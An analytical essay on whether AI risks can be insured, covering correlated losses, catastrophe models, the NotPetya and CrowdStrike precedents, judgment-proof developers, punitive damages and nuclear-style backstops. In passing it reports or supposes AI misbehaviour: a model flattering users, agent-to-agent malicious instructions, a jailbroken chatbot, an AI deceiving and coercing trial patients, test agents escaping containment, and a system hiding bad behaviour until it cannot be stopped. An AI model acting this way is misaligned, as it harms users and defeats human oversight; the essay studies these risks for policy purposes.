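Selling more policies doesn't help. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that remains in the average loss per policy however many policies the insurer adds:

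*q* × (1 − *q*) × (*S* − *I*)²

Here *q* is the chance of the shock, *S* is the average loss per policy when the shock happens, and *I* is the average loss when it doesn't. In the example, *q* is 0.005, *S* is $1 million and *I* is $5,000, so the standard deviation can't fall below about $70,000 per policy, seven times the expected loss. Growing from 10,000 policies to 10 million barely changes it, whereas if the losses were independent, that growth would cut it from about $1,000 to about $30.

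Reinsurance can help if the reinsurer also covers other kinds of disaster. Suppose it covers ten unrelated disasters, each with a 0.5 percent chance of happening in a given year and a cost of $10 billion. Two or more will happen in the same year only about once in 900 years, so the same $10 billion can back all ten. The cost of capital per policy falls from $99,000 to about $9,900. But someone first has to put up the $10 billion, and the AI shock has to be unrelated to the reinsurer's other business.

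Much weaker connections between policies can also matter. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke (2009) warn of "micro-correlations", which are too small to notice between any two policies. Legal Planet's *Insurance in a Complex World* (2009) describes their flood example, in which the correlation between two random American counties is about zero, but the connection becomes visible when researchers add up 500 counties, because large weather systems link distant places. Among the insurer's 10,000 policies, a correlation of 0.001 between each pair would raise the standard deviation from 10 losses to 33.

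### When sharing a risk makes insurers less safe

Pooling also works less well when losses have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of a loss falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose a loss ten times as large is always one-tenth as likely. Then losses between $100 million and $1 billion contribute as much to the expected loss as losses between $1 million and $10 million, so the average depends heavily on a few very large losses that may not have happened yet. For the Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, the average of a thousand outcomes is exactly as unpredictable as a single outcome.

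With even heavier tails, spreading money across more risks can increase the danger. Ibragimov and Walden showed in 2007 that this can happen even when losses have a maximum, as real losses do, if that maximum is large enough compared with the number of separate risks available.

*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) explains how this can prevent a market from forming even when insurers together have enough capital. In a simplified example, an insurer with $100 million of capital covers a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost $300 million, so it has a 1 percent chance of failing. If it splits its risk evenly with a similar insurer that covers a different disaster, each pays $150 million when either disaster happens, so each now has a 2 percent chance of failing. If ten such insurers share all their risks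 equally, one disaster costs each of them only $30 million, and they fail only if at least four happen in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 500,000.

All ten insurers would be safer in the large pool, but no two of them have a reason to start it. Ibragimov and colleagues call this a nondiversification trap. It can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, which means a failed insurer loses only its own capital. They think a central agency might be able to bring enough insurers together.

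Such an agency would need to pool disasters that happen independently. Ten insurers gain nothing by swapping policies if all their customers use the same model, because one fault would hit every insurer. And if only a few companies supply models, a pool that covers only AI risks will contain only a few large independent risks. Most of the diversification would have to come from hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks unrelated to AI.

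Customers may also doubt that an insurer with low prices could pay their claims. If the insurer with 10,000 policies had only $1 billion, it could pay each customer $100,000 after the shock, a tenth of what it had promised. According to *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015), customers who know their claims are correlated may buy more insurance as the price rises from a low level, and the market can settle into a state of failure.

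### What could make agents fail together

A single update from a model provider could make many agents fail at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the change about a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce some people's delusions. A similar change to a model behind thousands of customer-service agents might make them all grant refunds too readily. A provider can also retire a model, which forces many businesses to change their agents at about the same time.

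Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of the model access that businesses buy for their own software. This is good evidence of concentration, but it doesn't measure how many agents would fail together. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks the share of deployed agents that depend on these three companies.

Three providers are still much safer for an insurer than one. Suppose the 10,000 customers are divided evenly among three providers, each with its own 0.5 percent chance of a shock. The 1-in-200-year loss falls from $10 billion to about $3.4 billion, although the chance of at least one shock triples. To get this benefit, the insurer has to know which model each customer uses and avoid covering too many customers of one provider.

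Trout and colleagues name two other mitigating factors: each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Backups should work well when a model stops responding, but they work less well when it keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. A sudden switch could also overload the other providers. If three providers had equal shares and one failed, each of the other two would handle 50 percent more work.

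A backup model may not help in a cloud outage either if both models run in the same data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60 percent of the cloud services that agents depend on. Cyber insurers have modelled large cloud outages for years, so this is probably the shared risk they understand best.

A flaw in widely used software can expose many agents to the same attack. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have leaked confidential customer data. They have also written malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. So far these have been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues think fast repairs help limit this risk. But CSIS cites a Gallagher Re estimate that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from more than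 two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

Agents could also cause a shock by reacting to one another, even if none of them is faulty. Suppose many retailers' ordering agents notice that a supplier is running low and order extra stock. This worsens the shortage, so they order even more. Using several providers might not prevent this, because different models could reach the same sensible conclusion. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2023, when users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to act as an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues expect that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time, so the lack of serious losses so far is only mildly reassuring.

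A change in the law can raise the cost of every claim at once, whichever models the customers use. Insurers can reduce this risk by covering customers in several states or countries, since a ruling in one usually doesn't bind courts in another.

### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies used to send tax data to the Ukrainian government. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. The malware infected about 10,000 machines at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia.

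The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Insurers' share was roughly $3.3 billion, according to the reinsurance news site Artemis, and Merck accounted for about $2 billion of that share. Evans (2018), in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*, reported that about 90 percent of the insured loss came from silent coverage. Trout and colleagues give nearly the same figure for the silent share of insurers' exposure to AI agents today.

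The $3.3 billion is probably too high because it includes $1.75 billion for Merck's property policies, the most those policies could have paid, above a $150 million deductible. Merck put its total losses at about $1.4 billion, according to Zywave, an insurance data company, and later settled part of its claim for an undisclosed amount.

Verisk reported that two other victims of the attack, the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx, suffered large losses without any cyber cover. FedEx first disclosed a loss of $300 million, but Verisk later put the damage at about $1 billion. An insurer relying on early announcements could therefore have badly underestimated its exposure.

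Merck's policies covered "all risks" of physical damage and expressly included corrupted data. Its insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, arguing that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will. The trial judge pointed out that cyberattacks had become common and that insurers "did nothing to change the language" of the exclusion. The appeals court agreed that the exclusion didn't apply, because it required some kind of military action and NotPetya had reached Merck through an update to commercial accounting software.

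The last insurers settled in January 2024, with about $700 million still in dispute, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) noted that a ruling could have set a national precedent. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar case against Zurich in 2022, so the two Merck rulings are the main guidance courts have.

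Insurers had already begun to change their wording, partly because of the Lloyd's rule against silent coverage. Specialists interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Cyber Lessons for the Insurance Industry Continue Three Years After NotPetya* (2020) recommended separate cyber policies over partial cover inside other policies. From March 2023, Lloyd's also made its members exclude state-backed attacks from separate cyber policies if the attacks seriously impaired a country's ability to function. This exclusion removes some of the worst shared losses, but an insurer still has to prove who was behind an attack. In Merck's case the parties disputed who was responsible, and the courts never had to decide.

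NotPetya surprised property insurers, but the industry could afford the losses. It could probably also afford an AI shock of the same size. The greater worry is that insurers may again rely on an old exclusion to protect them from a new kind of loss, as they did unsuccessfully with NotPetya.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

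Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of this, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, estimated total insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. The total economic loss is much less certain because it depends on the losses of smaller companies, but a common estimate is at least $10 billion worldwide.

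Insurers paid so little partly because of retentions, policy limits and waiting periods. Cyber policies often pay for lost income only after an outage has lasted eight to twelve hours. If a policy covers only the time after the first eight hours, a shop whose systems were down for ten hours would recover two hours of lost income.

Many policies had these terms before the outage, and insurers did not respond by adding a market-wide exclusion like the one for state-backed attacks. Many cyber policies also expressly covered accidental failures at a supplier. Insurers therefore fared much better in the CrowdStrike outage than in NotPetya, although affected businesses still bore most of the cost.

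CSIS cites the CrowdStrike outage as an example of how a fault in an AI model could spread. Elsewhere, it argues that each organisation's own computer systems limit cyber losses, while losses from shared models have no such limit. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage are evidence against so sharp a contrast, because both spread through updates to shared software. Shared AI models may well be more dangerous than other shared software because they do a wider range of work, but this is a difference of degree.

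CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, and AI companies can do the same with models. If the provider in the earlier example gave its update to 1 percent of customers first and caught the fault there, the shock would cost $100 million instead of $10 billion. Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly. A model that had become slightly worse at spotting fraud might pass through every stage before anyone noticed.

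### Excluding the provider's mistakes

CSIS reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Low policy limits cap an insurer's loss from any one customer, but 2,000 policies with limits of $25 million each could in principle cost $50 billion. That is well above the low tens of billions that Trout and colleagues think the private market could absorb.

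Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, at least for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of upstream models, including outages, false statements and defects that affect many users. This exclusion would spare the insurer with 10,000 policies the $10 billion shock and leave it with about $50 million a year in independent losses, which it could cover cheaply.

The exclusion leaves the whole $10 billion loss with the 10,000 customers, at $1 million each. Many of them could recover little from their suppliers either. For example, the retailer that lost $2 million after a faulty model update would bear at least $1.94 million of it, even if it had bought a policy specifically for AI. It also couldn't have prevented the faulty update, because it had no control over the model.

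An insurer may find the exclusion hard to apply. Suppose the retailer's agent tells a shopper to mix two dangerous cleaning products. The model might have made this up, the retailer's instructions might have been unclear, or the agent might have copied the advice from a bad document. Trout and colleagues say that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a mistake in how a business set up the agent. Because the burden of proof is on the insurer, poor records would tend to help the retailer in court, though only after an expensive dispute.

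Even good logs may not show whether the update caused a particular error, because models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose tests show that the agent gave dangerous advice in 1 percent of conversations of this kind before the update and in 4 percent after it. Three-quarters of the errors are due to the update, so the insurer can argue that the update probably caused any particular one. If the rate had instead risen from 3 to 4 percent, the insurer would probably lose every case, even though the update had caused a quarter of the errors. If the provider had retired the old model, nobody could run the comparison.

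Insurers and policyholders can also disagree about how many events caused the losses. Suppose a policyholder's agent gives 500 customers the same bad advice and each loses $20,000, for a total of $10 million. The policy has a retention of $25,000 and a limit of $5 million per event. If this counts as 500 events, the insurer pays nothing, because each loss is smaller than the retention. If it counts as one event, the insurer pays $5 million. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify what makes losses related, for instance whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

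A cap on payments would protect deployers better than a complete exclusion. If each of the 10,000 policies paid up to $50,000 for an upstream failure, the shock would cost the insurer $500 million, and each customer would recover 5 percent of its loss. That would not help the retailer much, but the insurer would have a reason to find out which models its customers use and to press providers for safer updates. Zhu proposes separate annual limits for AI losses, which would also make an insurer's largest possible payout easier to calculate.

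### Catastrophe models

Insurers need to estimate the size of a shared shock before they can decide how much of it to cover. Modellers estimate hurricane damage by simulating thousands of storms and calculating what each would do to the buildings an insurer covers. For cyberattacks, they more often start with a few detailed scenarios.

Insurance Journal's *Global Malware Attack Could Cost Insurers $27 Billion* (2019) describes one such scenario, by Lloyd's and Aon, in which malware spreads around the world. The attack would cause $85 billion to $193 billion in economic losses, of which insurers would pay $10 billion to $27 billion, or about one-seventh at most. CyberCube and Guy Carpenter (2019) estimated that American insurers had a 1 percent chance each year of paying at least $14.6 billion for cyber catastrophes.

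NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both cost insurers far less than these estimates. That is weak evidence that the estimates are too high, because a loss with a 1 percent annual chance has about an 8 percent chance of happening within eight years. The models are most useful for comparing portfolios, for example to check whether an insurer has too many customers on one cloud service.

AI insurers have no comparable model yet. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging modelling companies, universities and regulators to start developing formal AI catastrophe scenarios. Each scenario would define the event, estimate the losses insurers should expect once in 100 or 250 years, and calculate how much capital those losses would use up. A committee of the British Parliament has called for similar tests.

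Such a model would depend heavily on how quickly someone notices the fault. Suppose an update makes the agents at 50,000 firms each grant $1,000 a day in refunds they should have refused. Together, the firms lose $50 million if they notice within a day and $1.5 billion if they take a month. A modeller could estimate the number of firms from providers' sales records, if the providers would share them. The time to detection is harder to estimate, because it depends on how closely each firm watches an agent that seems to be working normally.

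## Losses larger than the responsible firm

A company that causes a catastrophe can't lose more than it owns, and unlike an insurer, it usually doesn't have to hold capital against catastrophes. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay all the damages a court might award against it, even if it is rich by ordinary standards.

Shavell (1986) worked out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that if a firm might do harm *H* that is larger than its assets *A*, it takes only as much care as it would if the harm were *A*.

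Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion of assets and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its expected cost is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk is worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million to the developer, so the developer won't buy it. If the disaster happens, the victims recover about 1 percent of their losses.

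The developer would buy this safeguard only if it had at least $200 billion to lose. In a bankruptcy, its owners would lose the firm's future profits as well as its cash. If its shares were worth $300 billion, halving the risk would be worth $150 million to the owners, and they would want the safeguard. The most valuable AI companies therefore have stronger incentives to prevent harm than their cash alone would give them, although still weaker ones than the possible harm would justify.

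Judgment-proof firms also do too much of the dangerous activity. A product that earned $50 million a year would look profitable to the developer, even though it cost everyone else about $1 billion a year on average. Shavell gives the example of a utility that builds a nuclear plant because it can lose at most its $100 million in assets, while an accident could cost billions.

A negligence rule helps a little, because reasonable care then removes the whole liability. The developer would spend up to $10 million on such care, instead of $5 million under strict liability. (MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the comparison between the two rules depends on whether care costs money or only effort.)

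Such firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If a person with $30,000 buys cover for a $100,000 liability, 70 percent of the premium pays for harm he would not otherwise have had to pay for. For the developer, the share would be 99 percent. The firms that could do the most harm relative to their assets are therefore the least likely to buy full cover voluntarily.

### What compulsory insurance can repair

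Compulsory insurance works best when the possible harm is more than the firm could pay for but not more than an insurer could. Suppose a start-up with $5 million of assets has an agent with a 1 percent chance each year of doing $50 million of harm to outsiders. A $100,000 safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $250,000 a year, but it would save the start-up only $25,000 because the start-up can lose no more than its assets.

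Suppose the law requires the start-up's assets and insurance to add up to $50 million. The start-up has to buy about $45 million of cover, for about $450,000 before any loading. If the insurer can check the safeguard, it can take $225,000 off the premium. The safeguard then saves the start-up $250,000 in all, so the start-up installs it.

If the insurer can't check the safeguard, the start-up pays the same premium whether or not it is careful, and after paying it has only $4.55 million left to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that such a firm takes less care than it would without insurance. He adds that insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when the only victims are a firm's own customers, who can take the danger into account before they buy. The case for compulsory insurance is therefore strongest for harm to outsiders.

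Compulsory insurance gives much less incentive to the developer that might cause $1 trillion of harm. Suppose the law required $50 billion of cover, about the most that Trout and colleagues think private insurers would provide. Halving the risk would save the developer $25 million in premiums and $5 million of its own expected loss, far less than the safeguard's $100 million cost. The developer would need $190 billion of cover before the safeguard paid for itself. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, the law professor who led the 2024 report on insuring AI risks, puts the largest existing policies at around $10 billion.

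The insurer also has no financial reason to demand safeguards that would only reduce losses above its policy limit. With a $50 billion limit, it would pay the same amount whether the disaster cost $60 billion or $1 trillion.

An insurance requirement could still help by giving insurers a veto. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a developer would have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy before training or deploying a dangerous system. This would matter most if the developer's managers were overconfident. But an insurer with $50 billion at stake might approve a system that put $1 trillion of other people's property and lives at risk.

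Shavell discusses several other remedies. A minimum asset requirement keeps out firms with little to lose, but also some that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average. Governments can regulate safety directly or threaten managers with prison. Courts can make other parties liable, such as a parent company. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make rival AI firms share liability for one another's catastrophic failures, which would give each a reason to share its safety research. Five developers with $10 billion each could together pay $50 billion, or 5 percent of the $1 trillion.

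### Damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of the worst disasters before one happens, since nobody can collect damages afterward. A developer whose system caused a smaller, related harm would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger disaster it had risked.

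In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces patients into joining, and some fall ill. If training and deploying the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe one-millionth of the value that extinction would destroy. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, that comes to $80 billion for the eight billion people now alive.

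*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for one plaintiff's share:

punitive damages = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> ÷ *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could collect for. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is all the collectable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how much preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of *E*<sub>P</sub> over all the collectable harm. If halving one kind of injury would halve the catastrophic risk, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1. If it would cut that risk by only 10 percent, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 0.2, and the plaintiff gets a fifth as much for each dollar of loss as when *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1.

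Suppose the developer with $10 billion also has a 20 percent chance each year of a smaller failure with the same cause, in which its agents escape a test and do $200 million of damage. *N* is about $1 billion, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is 20 percent of $200 million, or $40 million. If the smaller failure happens, the punitive damages are $1 billion × (200 ÷ 40), or $5 billion, which the developer can pay. A 20 percent chance of paying $5 billion is an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If the $100 million safeguard halves both risks, it now saves the developer more than $500 million a year.

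The calculation works only if the jury estimates how likely the smaller failure was. Weil suggests that estimating *C*<sub>T</sub> mostly means adding up the harm the system actually did. In this example, that would replace $40 million with $200 million and cut the punitive damages to $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay only $200 million a year for a risk that costs others $1 billion.

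The chance of a disaster that didn't happen is much harder to estimate. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to try. If experts disagree by a factor of ten about a probability, the damages vary by a factor of ten too. Weil replies that juries' estimates can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. Weil adds that any policy on AI risk needs some estimate of this kind. That is fair, but a jury needs a dollar figure, while a regulator can use a ranking to decide which systems to inspect first.

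Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such noisy awards would make developers more careful, since they might spend the money on lawyers instead. Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee before each large training run, based on a survey that rewards experts for honest estimates. The government could charge this fee without waiting for a smaller failure, though setting it would require much the same guesses.

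American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Constitution's due process clause also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. The award in the example is 25 times the compensatory damages. The Court has allowed higher ratios when a defendant risked much greater harm than it caused. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it allowed $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly for that reason. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the greater harm it risked was a loss to the same plaintiff, not a hypothetical disaster for everyone. Weil thinks such damages are more likely to come through legislation than through the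 courts.

If a court capped the award at nine times, the developer would owe $1.8 billion and expect to pay $360 million a year. The $100 million safeguard would still be worth buying, but the developer would save just as much by preventing only the smaller failures, because the capped award would no longer depend on the size of the catastrophic risk.

The proposal could also make ordinary failures harder to insure. Many states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so the developer would have to pay them itself. Where insurers could pay, as Weil and colleagues hope, insurers' expected claims from this developer would rise from $40 million to about $1 billion a year. Part of that increase is intended, since the developer ought to bear the cost of the risk it creates. But insurers might refuse to cover the developer at all, which would also hurt victims of ordinary failures. *Insurability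 and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) similarly warns that strict liability for enterprises could raise insurance costs so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect.

Somebody also has to set the threshold above which harm counts as uninsurable. Weil's paper used $1 trillion, so a $900 billion disaster would add nothing to the punitive damages, even though no firm or insurer could pay for it. In the interview, Weil preferred to start with a lower threshold and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more insurance. The size of the insurance market would then be part of the evidence in each trial.

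The most serious weakness is that punitive damages reward a developer for preventing the smaller failures that warn of a disaster, even if the disaster remains just as likely. Suppose the developer cuts the chance of the smaller failure from 20 percent to 1 percent without changing the chance of the disaster. The formula now sets punitive damages at $100 billion after a failure, but the developer has only $10 billion, so its expected payment falls from about $1 billion to $100 million a year. Weil recognises that developers could eliminate small failures without addressing the larger risk, and wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely the two are connected. That would help only if the developer could pay the resulting damages.

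### Risks with no possible claimant

Weil groups three kinds of disaster together because the law can't make anyone pay for them in full. The first would bankrupt the developer and its insurers but leave the courts working, the second would destroy the courts, and the third would leave no survivors. Insurers could cover a small part of the first kind, but they can't meaningfully price the other two.

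An insurer could safely charge one dollar for a policy that promised $1 trillion after human extinction, because no one would survive to collect. For the same reason, a buyer would have no reason to pay even a dollar. The price would be the same whether the annual chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten, so it would contain no information about the risk.

If some people survived but the courts collapsed, nobody could enforce the victims' claims. The insurer's bonds might be worthless and its records gone. An insurer would have no reason to charge in advance for claims it expected never to pay. Governments can raise far more money than insurers, but Trout notes that even they would be judgment-proof in an existential catastrophe.

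### Do interest rates reveal the risk?

Investors might price the risk of extinction even though insurers can't. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would reflect it. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to be much richer, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract their money.

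A standard approximation is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × growth + annual chance of extinction

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, *γ* is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. Expected growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, would raise the rate to 31 percent. With growth still at 2 percent, a 10 percent annual chance of extinction would raise it from 3 to 13 percent.

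Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to come before faster growth. Surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries gave similar results. In an earlier version of the argument, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low in January 2023 and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. The data support the link between real rates and ordinary growth, but they include no episode of 30 percent growth or of widely expected extinction.

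Investors also have little reason to correct the mispricing. Someone who expects extinction in ten years could bet on higher interest rates, but would profit before then only if other investors came to expect it too. Borrowing to spend more now makes better sense, but one person can't spend enough to change market interest rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms, so its effect on interest rates is less clear than the formula suggests. For example, people who expected AI to invent expensive treatments for ageing might save more, not less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that interest rates could also rise because households compete to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives. In that case, a rise in rates would show that people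 expected AI to matter, but not that they expected it to kill them.

The evidence so far doesn't show that investors are growing more fearful of AI. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bond yields around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In the paper's model, this fall means investors came to expect slower growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both.

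The releases may not have caused the fall. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, when investors were rushing into government bonds. Three more releases came in November and early December 2023, as yields fell by about a percentage point in two months, mostly because investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates. The average covers only 15 events, so these two episodes could account for most of it. Andrews and Farboodi's statistical tests allow for other news but assume that the release dates were as good as random.

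Even with a perfect measurement, a safety regulator could not tell what it most wants to know, whether investors expect extinction or growth so fast that nothing is scarce. Andrews and Farboodi show that these outcomes, which they call "doom" and "bliss", have identical effects on asset prices in their model because money becomes useless in both. Share prices could also fall in either case. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth would raise both profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

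Interest rates are also too blunt to price a risk the size of the one in the developer's example. If that 0.1 percent annual risk were a risk of extinction, it would raise real rates by about 0.1 percentage points, and ordinary economic news can move rates that much in a day. The higher rate would apply to everyone, including developers with safe systems, so it would give no individual developer a reason to be careful.

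### Can the price of small failures prevent large ones?

The optimists' best answer is that nobody has to price the largest disasters directly. If the same faults cause small and large failures, a developer that pays for the small ones will fix faults that could also have caused a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face is a plausible example, because the damage was relatively small and better containment of test agents would also make a much worse escape less likely.

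Trout thinks insurers could speed this up, because an insurer with a lot to lose has reason to study how disasters could happen before one does. He notes that early nuclear insurers accurately estimated a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time estimated one in 20,000. American plants have since reduced critical safety incidents more than tenfold, although regulators and the industry's own inspectors deserve much of the credit.

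This works for AI only if small and large failures have common causes. In other industries, they sometimes don't. BP's Texas City refinery had a good record on ordinary workplace injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken its low injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it reduced wrong refunds and accidental file deletions but neglected the security of its most capable models.

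The small failures also have to happen first, and people have to notice them. Weil accepts that punitive damages would work poorly if developers expected few such warnings. In the clinical trial example, the system revealed its bad behaviour while people could still stop it, perhaps because it had narrow goals or didn't understand its situation. A more capable system might behave well until nobody could stop it.

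Somebody then has to make the developer pay enough for smaller failures to justify buying the safeguard. Without punitive damages, the developer in the example expects to pay $40 million a year for these failures. The safeguard halves both risks, which saves the developer $20 million on smaller failures and $5 million of its expected loss from the disaster. That total of $25 million is a quarter of what the safeguard costs. The smaller failures would have to cost the developer $190 million a year before it bought the safeguard. Cheaper safeguards might be worth buying even if the developer pays only what it does now for failures, and some of them may remove much of the catastrophic risk. But insurers are unlikely to pay much in either lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, so they have little reason yet to price such escapes.

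The payment also has to come in time to influence the next system. If a lawsuit takes three years, the verdict will concern agents far less capable than those in use by then. Weil therefore prefers legislation that specifies in advance what developers will owe, since courts can announce a new rule only when they decide a case.

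## Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government backstops

When a possible loss is too large for one insurer, the parties can divide it into layers and find a different payer for each. Suppose an AI developer wants cover for a disaster costing up to $40 billion. The developer pays the first $500 million itself. Insurers pay the next $1.5 billion and pass much of it on to reinsurers. A mutual owned by several developers pays the next $18 billion, and the government covers the last $20 billion. A $12 billion disaster would cost the mutual $10 billion and the government nothing. A $60 billion disaster would exceed the cover by $20 billion. The developer would have to pay that excess, and the victims would bear whatever it couldn't pay.

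The top layers are expensive for private investors to cover because they tie up a lot of money that is rarely needed. If the government's $20 billion layer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of paying out in full, its expected cost is $20 million a year. Investors who set aside the full $20 billion and wanted a 10 percent return would charge about $2 billion a year, a hundred times as much. A reinsurer could charge less by using the same capital to back unrelated disasters. A government can avoid most of this cost by borrowing the money after the disaster. That is the main economic argument for a backstop, although taxpayers still bear the risk.

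### How much private insurers could pay

Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for AI catastrophes above $50 billion, but they give no calculation for that limit. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers about $65 billion in 2005, and reinsurers alone now have more than $700 billion of capital. Insurers have the money to cover larger AI losses, but they lack a catastrophe model for AI and the decades of experience they have with hurricanes. One large AI loss or one good model could therefore raise or lower the limit severalfold.

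The estimate is also for what the whole market might pay for one event, not what one company can buy. OpenAI's reported cover of at most $300 million was far smaller.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Advocates of a government backstop for AI most often cite nuclear power as a precedent. In the 1950s, electric utilities were reluctant to build reactors without protection from accident claims, and private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised another $500 million from the government and capped the industry's total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

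The act still governs American reactors, but the layers have changed. The current figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the plan | About $15 billion, or $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge |
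| Third | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No set amount |

With the surcharge, the first two layers come to about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners pay nothing towards the second layer until an accident uses up the first. They then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full second layer would take almost seven years.

The government backstop that Trout and colleagues and CSIS both describe behind the two private layers existed in 1957 but has mostly ended. Congress began replacing the federal promise with industry money in 1975, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Each reactor owner then owed up to $5 million after an accident anywhere. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the owners' $400 million and the insurers' $160 million together reached the original $560 million, and the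 federal promise to large reactors effectively ended. The act now commits Congress only to consider further help. For large reactors, Price-Anderson is therefore closer to an industry pool with a liability cap than to a government backstop.

The act also simplifies claims. After a severe release of radiation, the reactor's owner must accept liability and give up most legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence or work out which supplier was at fault. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which keeps the risk out of policies that weren't priced to cover it.

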